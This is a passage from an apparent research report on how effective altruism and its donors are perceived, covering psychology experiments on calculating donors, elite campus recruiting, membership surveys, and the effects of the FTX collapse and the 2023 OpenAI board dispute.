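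### The grandmother who paid for mosquito nets

In Berman's scenario, Mary was choosing between strangers. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) made the choice harder by adding a relative. *The costs of being consequentialist* examined how people regard someone who lives by consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. In one story, a grandmother named Susan wins $2,000 and can either fix her grandson's car or give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies mosquito nets. In another, an engineer named Janet can spend the weekend with her lonely mother or help rebuild houses after a flood.

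In the first of four studies, 192 Americans each read one of two stories, with one of its endings, and rated the woman from 1 to 7. The table combines the ratings for both stories.

| Rating | Helped her relative | Helped strangers | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 | 1.61 |
| Good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 | 0.97 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 | 0.87 |
| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 | 0.81 |
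| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 | 0.37 |
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 | 0.02 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0.00 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 | 0.42, in favour of helping strangers |

Participants rated the woman who helped strangers as much less loyal, a very large difference by the standards of psychology, but they thought her just as moral as the other woman and a better candidate for president. They gave both women about the same score for "altruistic, empathic motives" but judged the one who helped strangers far more strategic. They seem to have thought that she cared about people in general but might let down someone close to her.

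Participants reacted more strongly to another kind of consequentialist, one who would harm an innocent person to save several others. They thought such a person was less moral and less trustworthy, and gave them less money in economic games.

*Biased benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2021), which mentions effective altruism in its subtitle, tested the same conflict. Participants judged it less morally acceptable to help distant strangers at the expense of someone socially closer than to help the closer person, although helping the strangers did more good. They also thought worse of their relationship with a helper who chose the strangers, and later cooperated less with such a helper. In a 2019 draft, Law and colleagues reported that people generally approved of helping both near and distant people, but disapproved when helping strangers left someone close without help.

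Other research supports this reading. *Against Empathy Bias* describes two studies with 604 people, which found that participants considered it most moral to feel equal empathy for everyone. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people judge someone's morality mainly by whether she respects moral rules, and her sensitivity to consequences has little effect. If so, Susan's choice of the nets would offend people because it breaks a moral rule about how to treat a grandmother, and the number of lives saved would make little difference.

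That limits what the two sets of experiments can explain. Most advice from effective altruists concerns money that a donor was going to give to charity anyway, so moving it from guide dogs to eye surgery doesn't deprive a grandson of money for a car repair. Carol Sue Snowden's gift to her library is a harder case, because she knew the children who used it. To explain why ordinary effective giving might make a bad impression, researchers need an experiment in which nobody close to the donor loses out.

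### Donors who feel and donors who calculate

*Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025; first version 2020) came closest to that experiment. The paper, which reports seven studies, contrasted "deliberators", who think about the cost-effectiveness of charities, with "empathizers", who respond to their feelings for the people in need. Participants thought the deliberators less moral and less desirable as social partners. Everett's participants had seen no difference in morality between the two women they judged, so a calculating style may damage a donor's reputation in a way that choosing strangers over family does not.

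Participants also predicted this penalty accurately. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, people became more likely to donate to causes that evoked more empathy but did less good per dollar. This is the best experimental evidence here that concern about image can move donations away from effective charities.

The image at stake here, though, is the donor's own rather than the movement's. A woman may avoid a charity she found in a spreadsheet because she doesn't want her friends to think her cold, even if she has never heard of effective altruism. Such reluctance would have existed before Berger and Penna's article, and better press for the movement would not remove it. If Montealegre and colleagues are right, however, people should give more effectively when nobody is watching.

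Two other sets of results suggest that observers look for signs of emotion. Johnson and Park (2021), in *Moral signaling through donations of money and time*, found that people see giving time as more virtuous than giving money, even though they correctly believe that money helps more people. This is apparently because volunteers look more emotionally invested. The amount given may hardly matter. In one study from *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, a donor who gave $30 a month got about the same ratings as one who gave $6 (2.69 against 2.44). A donor moved by empathy was rated much higher than one who wanted to relieve her own distress (3.19 against 1.94). Effective altruists ask donors to care mainly about how much good a gift does, but this seems to be among the things that least affect how their friends see them.

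### Do donors feel accused, or do they see a warning sign?

The explanation from do-gooder derogation has three steps:

1. A donor compares her own gift with the effective altruist's and sees that hers did less good.
2. She expects the effective altruist to think less of her for it.
3. She protects her opinion of herself by disparaging him, for instance as smug or cold.

Under the rival explanation, a person can be wary of a calculating donor without feeling accused. She treats his calculation as a clue to what sort of friend he would be. If he helps people only where he calculates that it is justified, he may not help her when she is ill and the same hours would do more good elsewhere. Srinivasan makes a similar point about the bereaved friend. This concern is a sensible reason to be wary of the donor, but not a reason to think that his charity is a bad one.

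An experiment could separate the effects of the observer's situation and the donor's character by varying each independently. All participants would read about a man who gives to the most cost-effective charity he can find.

| Change to the experiment | If observers feel accused | If observers see a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| They first describe their own last gift and how he would judge it | They like him less | No change |
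| They already give to the same charity | The dislike disappears | The dislike remains |
| They learn that he nursed his sick mother for a year | The dislike remains | The dislike shrinks |
| He gives the same sum to the same charity out of feeling alone | The dislike remains | The dislike disappears |

Each existing study fills in part of this table. Changing the order of the questions gave Minson and Monin's students no information about what vegetarians are like, so a warning sign can't explain why the ratings fell. Everett's results fit the warning-sign explanation better. People who feel accused should rate their accuser lower in every role, but his participants thought the woman who helped strangers would make a worse wife, an equally good boss and a better president. They seem to have been judging what they could rely on her for. Montealegre's comparison also fits the warning-sign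 explanation, but a deliberator both does the sums and shows less feeling than an empathizer, and either difference could put people off.

For charitable giving, the warning-sign explanation therefore has more support than expected reproach, which is plausible but nearly untested. If donors feel accused, effective altruists should stop implying that other gifts fall short. If donors see a warning sign, politeness won't help much, and members would do better to show that they are good friends and relatives.

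### Whether the suspicion is fair

Research on real altruists suggests that observers are partly right. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, a 2025 study, compared effective altruists with people who had made extraordinary sacrifices for strangers and with ordinary adults. The effective altruists gave less weight than the ordinary adults to traditional cooperative values such as reciprocity. They were also more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of others, the attitude that Everett's participants disliked most. In all three groups, people who put more weight on family loyalty were less inclined towards impartial giving. Loyalty to a wider group, however, was associated with a stronger inclination towards it.

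The charge of coldness has less support. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues surveyed 1,716 Americans for *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*. Those who agreed more strongly that we should help others regardless of our relationship to them expressed more concern for people overall, and spread it more evenly. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, from January 2026, found that more empathic effective altruists chose effective charities more often in a donation task. Good Good Good's *No more 'heart vs. head'* reports that, on average, the effective altruists stood out for reflective reasoning and organ donors for empathy.

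People who live with impartial altruists are best placed to judge what they are like at home. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues asked them, and reported the result in the title of their paper, *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*. The partners were similarly altruistic, which may be why they were content, and people who would have minded may have left or never started the relationship. Even so, strangers who read a paragraph about Susan seem to predict a worse home life than the families of such people describe.

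### Splitting the gift

Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene, then both psychologists at Harvard, tested a remedy in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (2023). Donors could keep supporting their favourite charity by splitting their donation between it and a highly effective one. Participants first named their favourite, then read a description of Deworm the World, which treats children for parasitic worms.

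Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023) reports that when people had to choose between an effective charity and another charity, only 18% chose the effective one. When they could also divide the money equally, most did, and the total going to the effective charity rose by 76%. An offer of matching funds added a further 55%.

These figures imply that the split attracted both donors who would otherwise have given the effective charity nothing and donors who would have given it everything. Suppose 100 people give $100 each. With a straight choice, 18 of them give the effective charity a total of $1,800. A 76% increase makes that $3,168. But if more than 50 people choose the split, they give it over $2,500, which leaves fewer than seven people giving it their full $100. So about eleven of the original 18 give it less than they otherwise would have.

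Splitting a donation is still a good trade if charities differ as much as effective altruists believe. Suppose a donor plans to give $1,000 to her local library, where each dollar does one unit of good, and an effective charity does 100 units per dollar. Giving everything to the library produces 1,000 units. An equal split produces 50,500, with 500 from the library and 50,000 from the effective charity. Giving everything to the effective charity produces 100,000. Splitting therefore does about half as much good as the best option, but about 50 times as much as her original plan. Caviola and Greene observe that donors can increase their impact far more by choosing better charities than by giving larger amounts.

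The two psychologists turned the idea into a website, Giving Multiplier, which adds between 9% and 90% to a donation if at least 10% of it goes to an effective charity from the site's list. If it added 45% to the equal split, each charity would receive $725. Somebody has to provide the extra $450, and about a third of donors in the studies and on the site were willing to contribute to a matching fund. If those contributors would otherwise have given the $450 to the effective charity, that charity really gains only $275, and the library's extra $225 comes at the effective charity's expense.

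The Giving Multiplier site raised $1.5 million from about 3,500 donations in its first 14 months. Caviola and Greene report in *Giving Multiplier after 14 months* that most of the money went to highly effective charities and came from donors new to effective altruism. That is a success with people who might find the movement smug, though the sum is less than half a percent of what GiveWell directed in 2025.

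Caviola and Greene measured what people chose, not whether they felt less judged, so splitting donations may work simply because people like to do two good things at once. But donors were keener to pair their favourite charity with one described as effective than with one described as popular, so they apparently don't object to effectiveness as long as they can also support their favourite.

None of these experiments measured donations to AI safety or how people judge those who make them. The results might apply to some AI safety donors more than others. A donor who talks about trillions of future people could look even less loyal than Susan, because those people are such distant strangers. But a mother who gives to the same organisation because she fears for her own children probably wouldn't look disloyal.

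## Recruiting at elite universities, and who joined, up to 2022

Effective altruists reasoned about people as they had about charities. If the best charity does a hundred times as much good per dollar as an ordinary one, perhaps the best-placed person does a hundred times as much good in a career as an ordinary person, and recruiters with little time should look for that person first. They recruited mainly at a few famous universities.

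### Why recruiters wanted a few talented graduates

The 80,000 Hours employee who regretted in 2015 that the organisation's choice of audience looked elitist also explained the choice. 80,000 Hours hoped eventually to advise all graduates, but for the next year or two it would concentrate on "especially talented graduates in their 20s", because start-ups usually do best by pleasing a small market first and it had had most of its success with these readers. But about two-thirds of the career guide's sections applied to everyone, and members could point to those when talking to somebody the site might put off.

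The focus lasted longer than a year or two. In April 2020, 80,000 Hours still put at least half of its effort into English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had perhaps a 5% or better chance of succeeding in one of its priority careers, which included AI policy and jobs at effective altruist organisations. It planned no new detailed articles on global health or animal welfare, and hoped other groups would advise people over 35. By then more people were finding the movement through 80,000 Hours than by any other route. One reader complained that 80,000 Hours had once taught people how to think about careers and now seemed to want "to recruit readers to work in AI and ops".

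80,000 Hours responded to worries that it served only graduates of the world's top 20 universities by saying that about half the staff at effective altruist organisations had not attended one, which means about half had. Only 20% of the members who answered the 2019 survey run by Rethink Charity had been undergraduates at a top-20 university. The staff figure may include later degrees, but graduates of these universities still seem to have been far more common among staff than among members.

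The Centre for Effective Altruism had similar priorities. In *CEA's plans for 2021*, it aimed to bring in students and young professionals, "particularly from top universities and underrepresented groups", and ruled out work on mid-career professionals. It gave extra help to groups at 16 "focus universities", including Oxford, Harvard, Stanford and Hong Kong. It had picked these universities mainly for their record of producing Nobel laureates, politicians, major philanthropists and other influential graduates.

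In late 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism put a price on the strategy when it advertised for "campus specialists", who would each spend at least two years building up a group at one of these universities. It thought the best of them would help to produce about ten people a year for the most valuable jobs, and its calculation ran roughly like this:

1. Each recruit adds $2 million of value a year. This follows a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours that people in the most useful jobs create millions.
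2. Each works for 40 years. The Centre discounts future value by 20% a year, so a whole career is worth about five times a single year, or $10 million.
3. Ten recruits are therefore worth about $100 million, or a little over $80 million if they need an extra year to get started. The Centre's own total was around $80 million.
4. Some of the ten would have found the movement anyway, which cuts the total several-fold.

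If the last step removes three-quarters of the value, $20 million remains. A specialist in the United States with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000, so the estimate could be 250 times too high and still cover the salary. But the programme's staff also expected to fund any group that found a good use for $3 million a year, and to cover that amount, the estimate can be only about seven times too high. The estimate is based on a figure of $2 million that nobody has measured.

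The Centre also had evidence from a survey in which Open Philanthropy asked 217 people whose careers it considered especially promising for the long-term future what had helped them most. On average, they had first come across the ideas at college age, and groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact they credited to all local groups. However, because the survey covered people Open Philanthropy already rated highly, it doesn't show how many equally useful people the same effort would have found at less famous universities.

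Readers of the advertisement argued about this. One pointed out that about a third of Nobel prizes had gone to people with first degrees from outside the world's top 100 universities. Another answered that an organiser on a single campus needs talented students to be close together, however many there are elsewhere. That is a good reason to send the first organiser to Stanford but a weaker one to send the fifth, because effective altruists themselves advise asking what the next dollar will do.

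### The costs that members named

*On elitism in EA* (2022), by two members of the movement, defended a preference for prestigious backgrounds when filling senior posts or looking for co-founders, but warned that an elitist reputation could "kneecap recruitment efforts". People who hear that they have far less potential than a select few may become discouraged. Hiring from the same 10 or 20 universities encourages groupthink, and a prestigious degree doesn't show that someone wants to help others.

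One commenter thought the biggest cost, which had been overlooked, was that the people deciding how to help the world would be those who least needed help and knew least about what its problems feel like. Another objected that elite universities select for money as well as ability. This commenter wrote that only 20% of Oxford students had paid work, compared with 57% of students nationally, and that Oxford discourages undergraduates from relying on a job to support themselves.

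The thread also discusses whether elite degrees predict good work. Someone who hired for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs and said he had noticed no link between attending a famous university and doing well on its test tasks. A colleague asked for the analysis, but the organisation did not collect the data. The man who had screened the applicants then counted the research and executive staff and found that 13 of 41 had attended a top-25 university, as had 5 of the 12 who managed people. He acknowledged that this might weaken his point.

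In *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, Pinsent (2023) asked why the movement had offered $50,000 scholarships to secondary-school pupils when the money could have reached a larger, less elite group of young people.

### From a campus talk to a job

Organisers describe recruitment as a funnel, because fewer people remain at each step.

Recruiting at universities starts with the student group. Harvard EA said its main advantage was its access to "young, promising, and well-connected students". *Growth and engagement in EA groups*, a census from December 2022, counted 309 active groups. Of these, 150 were at universities, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. Newcomers who liked a talk could join an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that typically lasts eight weeks.

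Keen members then went to a conference. Three EA Global conferences in 2022 drew about 1,300 to 1,500 people each, according to *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*, whereas three in 2017 had drawn about 1,200 in total. Organisers also counted "connections". About 1,200 people who returned feedback forms reported over 36,000 of them, or about 30 each.

Members could apply to talk to 80,000 Hours about their careers. It held about 200 of these conversations in 2019 and was accepting only a fifth of applicants in early 2020. 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) reports that advisors held over 800 calls in 2021 and spoke with about half of those who applied.

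The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Retrospective* on 63 mostly new university groups that the Centre mentored in late 2022 shows most clearly how quickly the number of people falls from one stage of recruitment to the next.

| Step | People | Share of those at events |
|---|---|---|
| Attended an event in the past year | almost 4,000 | 100% |
| Finished the introductory fellowship in 2022 | almost 700 | about 17% |
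| Went to a conference in 2022 | 250 | about 6% |
| "Highly engaged", by organisers' own count (27 groups only) | 104–119 | unknown |
| Became highly engaged because the group existed (the Centre's guess) | 15–25 | unknown |

To count as highly engaged, a member had to understand the ideas, reason well and act on them, for instance in planning a career. The Centre distrusted this measure because organisers interpreted it differently and tended to overcount. Recruiters still cared about it most, and the Centre wanted each of its campus specialists to produce at least eight highly engaged members a year. That target gave organisers a reason to see each newcomer as a possible hire, which may help explain why Crystal Lin felt "instrumental" in Toronto.

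About 3,300 people came to an event but did not finish the fellowship that year. Some must have had exams, found the talk dull or thought the members smug. Organisers counted those who stayed, but without the reasons the others left, the figures can't show how many recruits the movement lost because of its image.

*The career and the community* (2019) describes how effective altruism announced that it was short of talent rather than money, which misled keen, talented graduates who had not yet built up skills at work. They failed to find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned with it. Telling people they are exceptional and then rejecting them may turn them into critics who know the movement well.

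According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*, about 58,000 people took some active step to explore the ideas across all its programmes in 2025. Of these, 10,000 engaged repeatedly, including 4,900 who had begun to act on the ideas. The Centre also traced about 2,700 recent participants to jobs it considers high-impact. Elite campuses remain a priority, and in *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program* the Centre aims to have at least ten exceptional groups at top universities by June 2027. 80,000 Hours (2025) has reached a mass audience through video, and one film about AI has 5.1 million views.

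### Who joined

Nolan and Forlini quote the 2024 membership survey correctly in Fortune, but they credit it to the movement's online forum rather than to Rethink Priorities, which ran it and received 2,078 responses. Compared with earlier surveys, it shows that the membership is slowly becoming older and less white.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
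| White | 88.5% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Average age | 29.7 | 30.7 | 30.6 | 32.4 |

In 2024, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and only 4.5% on the right. In 2019, the latest year with data, over 90% had a degree or were studying for one. Of those who named their universities in 2024, almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25 and almost 80% one of the top 200. Oxford was the most common, at 4.7%.

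Nobody knows how well these respondents represent the membership. Less committed members probably answer less often, and about 40% fewer people took part in 2024 than in 2022, so the small rise in the share of men may not reflect a real change.

An elite education did not make members experts in the causes they chose. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, interviewed members and others working on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. One interviewee said that people from hedge funds had started GiveWell and philosophers had started Giving What We Can, and concluded that "everybody is self-taught", but thought members had largely made up for their lack of formal training. Another wondered how well a clever outsider can learn a field by reading.

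### Narrow appeal or narrow recruiting

A group can be scarce in a movement because its members dislike the ideas or because they haven't heard of them. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* explains why membership figures alone can't show which is the reason. Suppose 40% of new members are students. If students make up 30% of the people who hear about the movement, they join at about one and a half times the rate of others who hear about it. If they make up 60%, they join at less than half the rate of others.

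In 2022 Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 938 students at New York University (NYU). About 41% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 7.4% could explain it. After reading a one-page introduction, 25% agreed strongly with the ideas (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale). The researchers classed 83 students (8.8%) as especially sympathetic, because they agreed, wanted to learn more, and scored highly on two scales measuring concern for effectiveness and for distant others. Only 12 of the 83 clearly knew what effective altruism was. Scaled up to the whole university, these figures implied about 3,800 sympathetic students whom the movement had not reached.

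Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, were more likely to know about effective altruism (a correlation of 0.17) but no more likely to agree with it. The ideas also didn't appeal especially to students at NYU, a selective university, where 11.8% scored at least 5 out of 7 on both of the two scales, compared with 14% of an online sample of the general American public. Awareness seemed to rise with recruiting. In surveys of about 100 people on each campus, 17% at Stanford and 3% at Columbia had heard of the movement, roughly in line with organisers' efforts there.

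So the movement's educational elitism comes largely from where it recruited. But agreeing with a page of text is easy. About 63% of the NYU students said they could imagine giving away 10% of their income, but at most two of the 938 signed up for the movement's newsletter. The few who would change their careers may resemble existing members more than the many who only say they agree do.

Elite recruiting explains the shortage of women less well. At NYU, women were as likely as men to know what effective altruism was and to agree with it. In the 2024 membership survey, women were more likely than men to have discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours (19.5% against 14.3%) or a local or university group (11.4% against 7.2%). Non-white members were also more likely than white members to have discovered it in these ways. Men more often came from LessWrong, a forum about rationality, or the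 blog Astral Codex Ten. The channels that critics call elitist therefore brought in a more varied group than these two websites did.

In the NYU survey, about three-quarters of the 69 or so students who could explain effective altruism agreed with it, and only eight disagreed. Students who disliked what they first heard may never have learned enough to explain it, so these results don't rule out a bad first impression.

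AI safety appealed to students less than effective altruism in general did. Of seven kinds of career the researchers described, students were least interested in reducing risks from AI. Men and students of science and technology were more interested than others, while humanities students and more politically liberal students were less interested. These differences were modest, and the survey predated ChatGPT, but they suggest that wider recruiting for AI safety in 2022 would still have attracted disproportionate numbers of men and engineers.

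## The FTX collapse and the OpenAI board dispute, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 effective altruists expected to have far more money than before, largely because of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had taken up earning to give after meeting MacAskill as a student, and by 30 he was a billionaire who promised to give away nearly all his money. A member recalls in the comments on *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* that someone handed out hundreds of stickers at the movement's London conference that year, showing Bankman-Fried on a beanbag with the words "what would SBF do?". The member couldn't tell whether the stickers were admiring or a joke about other people's admiration. The same member found only two passing mentions of a possible fall in the money's value in MacAskill's 6,300-word piece on the movement's funding, written in May 2022.

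FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. It had lent billions of dollars of its customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which could not repay the money. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### The lost grants

The FTX Future Fund had opened in February 2022, with MacAskill as an adviser and AI safety among its main causes. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and had committed about $160 million by September. Its whole team resigned the day before the bankruptcy, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Anyone who had hired staff or left a job because of a promised grant had to look for money elsewhere.

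Lawyers for FTX's creditors could also demand back money that groups had already received. They sought records of $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety. The Alignment Research Center, another AI safety group, chose to return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million.

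These sums cover only part of what AI safety lost, and the grants that were promised but never paid are harder to count. Those grants were lost because the donor went bankrupt, not because of the movement's image, and they would have been lost even if the donor had been honest and popular. Effective altruism lost its second-largest donor and much of its reputation at the same time, so either loss could explain almost any decline after November 2022.

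### What members said

Rethink Priorities was already running its 2022 membership survey when FTX failed, and in December it added questions about the crisis. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people. They rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. About 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public.

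The crisis gave 58% of members concerns about central organisations such as CEA and Open Philanthropy, but only 25% had new concerns about the movement's principles. Members who prioritised long-term causes, including AI, were less worried than those who favoured global poverty or mental health, and less likely to avoid being associated with the movement. The members most likely to work on AI safety therefore seem to have been the least put off.

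Only 1,012 of the 3,567 people who completed the main survey agreed to answer the questions about FTX, and another 300 answered them separately. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, or may already have left the movement. A Rethink Priorities staff member acknowledged that the survey's design made it hard to establish what had caused the fall in satisfaction, but thought the answers to the direct questions about FTX were still evidence that the crisis was a cause.

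A year later, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* found that satisfaction was a little lower still among a smaller group of 398 respondents (6.77, against 6.99 after the collapse). Of these, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Far fewer had stopped working on any of its projects (4.3%) or donating to them (2.5%).

About three-quarters of the 398 respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied. The reasons most often rated "very important" were how the movement ranked causes (22%), its leadership (20%) and its record on diversity and inclusion (19%). Fewer cited too much emphasis on AI, extinction or the far future (16%) or FTX (13%). Elitism, meaning a preference for certain universities, came up often enough for the researchers to give it a category, but it was not among the leading complaints.

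Average satisfaction in the full membership survey of 2024 was then 7.11, almost the same as the 7.16 recorded in 2022. But an average can stay level or even rise because unhappy people leave. If 100 members have an average satisfaction of 7.2 and the ten unhappiest, who average 4, drop out, the average rises to 7.6 without anyone becoming happier. About 40% fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022, so departures could have hidden a good deal of discontent. In *EA Survey 2022*, 84.1% of members expected to be involved three years later, but this figure also excludes people who had already left.

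### Pledges, conferences and career advice

People's actions are better evidence than their reported satisfaction. *Estimating EA Growth Rates* (2023), by a CEA employee, collects figures from 14 organisations and extrapolates from data up to August to the end of 2023. The last column of the table combines the two yearly changes.

| | 2022 against 2021 | 2023 against 2022 (projected) | 2023 level, if 2021 = 100 |
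|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches for effective altruism | +186% | −21% | 226 |
| Google searches for existential risk from advanced AI | +42% | +269% | 524 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | +22% | −44% | 68 |
| Number of donors to effective charities | −7% | −4% | 89 |
| Money from smaller donors | −13% | +24% | 108 |
| Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund | +111% | +27% | 268 |

Interest in AI risk grew about fivefold while new pledges fell by a third. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX went bankrupt, so AI safety gained a large new audience just as the scandal damaged effective altruism's reputation. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for AI safety work, was receiving more applications, though some may have come from people who had lost FTX funding. Searches for effective altruism stayed well above their 2021 level, but many of those in 2022 must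 have come from people who had heard about the fraud accusations against FTX's founder.

Pledges fell most. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* reports a drop of about 70% in new pledges, compared with the 44% in the table. Luke Freeman, who then led Giving What We Can, replied that the months chosen for the comparison exaggerated the effect, but confirmed that daily pledges and new donors had dropped sharply in mid-November. EA Funds, the movement's donation platform, had only 6% more donors in December 2022 than in November, compared with an average increase of 36% in the five previous years.

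Attendance at effective altruism conferences also fell. The three EA Global conferences of 2022 drew roughly 3,900 to 4,500 people in total. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2023) counted 2,695 attendees at EA Global in the first half of 2023 and another 1,641 at EAGx, the cheaper conferences that local organisers run. In all of 2024, EA Global drew 2,870 attendees (CEA, 2024), roughly 26% to 36% fewer than in 2022. Some people went more than once, and CEA later counted 2,294 separate individuals.

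In *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025), the forum's interim lead describes a steady fall in use from early 2023 through 2024. Monthly users in November 2024 were 35% below their November 2022 peak, though the FTX scandal had helped create that peak. At Dutch universities, about 212 students finished the introductory fellowship in 2023, down from about 291 in 2022.

Demand for career advice held up better. An outreach staff member at 80,000 Hours reported that applications for advising, website visits and new newsletter subscriptions all dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered by the third quarter. *Estimating EA Growth Rates* projected 2% more advising calls for the year. This matters for AI safety because 80,000 Hours was the most common way into the movement and had long steered its readers towards careers in AI.

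### How much of the decline was reputational

The conference figures are the weakest evidence about reputation, because CEA was deliberately spending less. It spent $1.7 million on the venue and catering for about 1,500 people in London in 2023, and $800,000 for about 1,400 in 2024. It cut weekend dinners and reduced snacks. Some of the people it most wanted to attend told its staff they hadn't applied because they doubted they were worth the cost of a place. *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, says the organisation "explicitly deprioritized" growing the community during 2024. Growth returned in 2025 after CEA made it a goal again.

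Pledges are closer to a test of reputation, since signing one costs the organisation very little. But Freeman also explained that the board above him had ordered a pause in the giving-season campaigns for legal reasons. The pause fell in the weeks when most people pledge. He added that his larger donors, who had often made their money in technology or finance, had been giving less since markets fell in early 2022.

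*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* argues convincingly that cryptocurrency losses don't explain why donors pulled back so suddenly in November 2022, because Bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022. They also can't explain why people spent less time on a free forum. But the argument doesn't account for the paused campaigns, or for the cuts CEA and other organisations made to their outreach after the collapse. 80,000 Hours did very little marketing in the last quarter of 2022, and its staff thought this contributed to the dip.

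Freeman's account of how the damage spread is the most convincing part of the case that reputation mattered. Most of the public had never heard of effective altruism, so their opinion of it could hardly fall. The people who knew about FTX were members, including those who used to persuade friends to pledge. Many of them went quiet, as did some better-known supporters, and people who had been close to pledging held back. Rethink Priorities' findings support his account, since 38% were less willing to be associated with the movement and 31% later stopped using its name.

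It is harder to say whether AI safety lost recruits. The staff member from 80,000 Hours argued that 2022 had been an unusually good year and that the movement was returning to a normal rate of growth. Another commenter argued that a flat year was a bad one, because the movement should have grown along with the rapid rise in public interest in AI risk, and compared effective altruism to a company whose share price stays flat while the rest of its sector rises by 35%. That seems right about effective altruism, but a flat year for the movement did not necessarily mean fewer recruits for AI safety. Someone who became interested after reading about ChatGPT could go straight to an AI safety course or job without going through an effective altruism group.

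### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman came back. He returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

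Because the board did not fully explain at the time why it had fired Altman, many people concluded that effective altruists had tried to stop a successful company out of fear of its product. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed what he called the directors' religion of effective altruism. There is little evidence for this account of their motives. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and a law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI reported in March 2024 that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

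The OpenAI board dispute had little visible effect on survey responses. Rethink Priorities began its follow-up survey less than four weeks after the dispute, but only 4% of respondents who gave reasons for dissatisfaction named OpenAI as a very important one. That was about 12 people, compared with about 40 for FTX.

In November 2023, effective altruism lost most of whatever influence it had inside OpenAI, a loss for AI safety that membership figures don't measure. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 had come with a board seat for Karnofsky, who left in 2021, the year Toner joined. The staff who threatened to resign had large stakes in the company, as did Microsoft and other investors, so a board with a better public image might well have lost too. The movement's reputation mattered more afterwards, when opponents of AI safety could point to it to explain what had happened.

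### What critics said after FTX

Hostility to effective altruism was growing before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Freeman traced it to the months just before MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism, that August. Less than four weeks before the bankruptcy, MIT Technology Review complained that the movement's interest in the far future was putting decisions in the hands of "a small set of technocrats". After November, critics could also cite the fraud at FTX, and they focused much more on AI.

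Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, wrote in Wired that same month that effective altruism was pushing a dangerous "brand" of AI safety. She argued that its donors had paid for a race to build ever more general AI in the name of preventing a catastrophe, while the resulting systems were already harming people. The grant to OpenAI supports her claim about funding. But Microsoft put $1 billion into the company in 2019, over 30 times as much, so the race would probably have happened anyway. Gebru also wanted more regulation of AI companies, so she could have been an ally on that issue of the people she was attacking. This made her criticism potentially more damaging to AI safety than a dispute over guide dogs.

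In 2023, Truthdig's *Giving Altruism a Bad Name* called the movement's approach to giving "elitist, condescending" and, worst of all, ineffective. It draws mainly on the experience of Anthony Kalulu, a Ugandan farmer who has lived most of his life in extreme poverty and still went whole days without food in 2015. He runs the Uganda Community Farm and wants to build a plant to process local crops, because farmers in his area have no dependable way to sell their produce. In 2021 he wrote to about a hundred effective altruists, asking them to post about his work on social media rather than donate. One agreed. Another replied that he usually shared projects "vetted by GiveWell or a similar organization" and asked why Kalulu thought his was more effective than the others.

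The reply is polite and reasonable by the movement's own standards, and Kalulu understandably found it crushing. He argues more broadly that people in poor countries know best what keeps them poor, while raters in San Francisco favour whatever they can measure quickly. A new crop-processing plant has no record to measure, so it can't qualify for funding, and without funding it will never build one. Kalulu adds that the Gates Foundation has at least sometimes funded tiny local groups.

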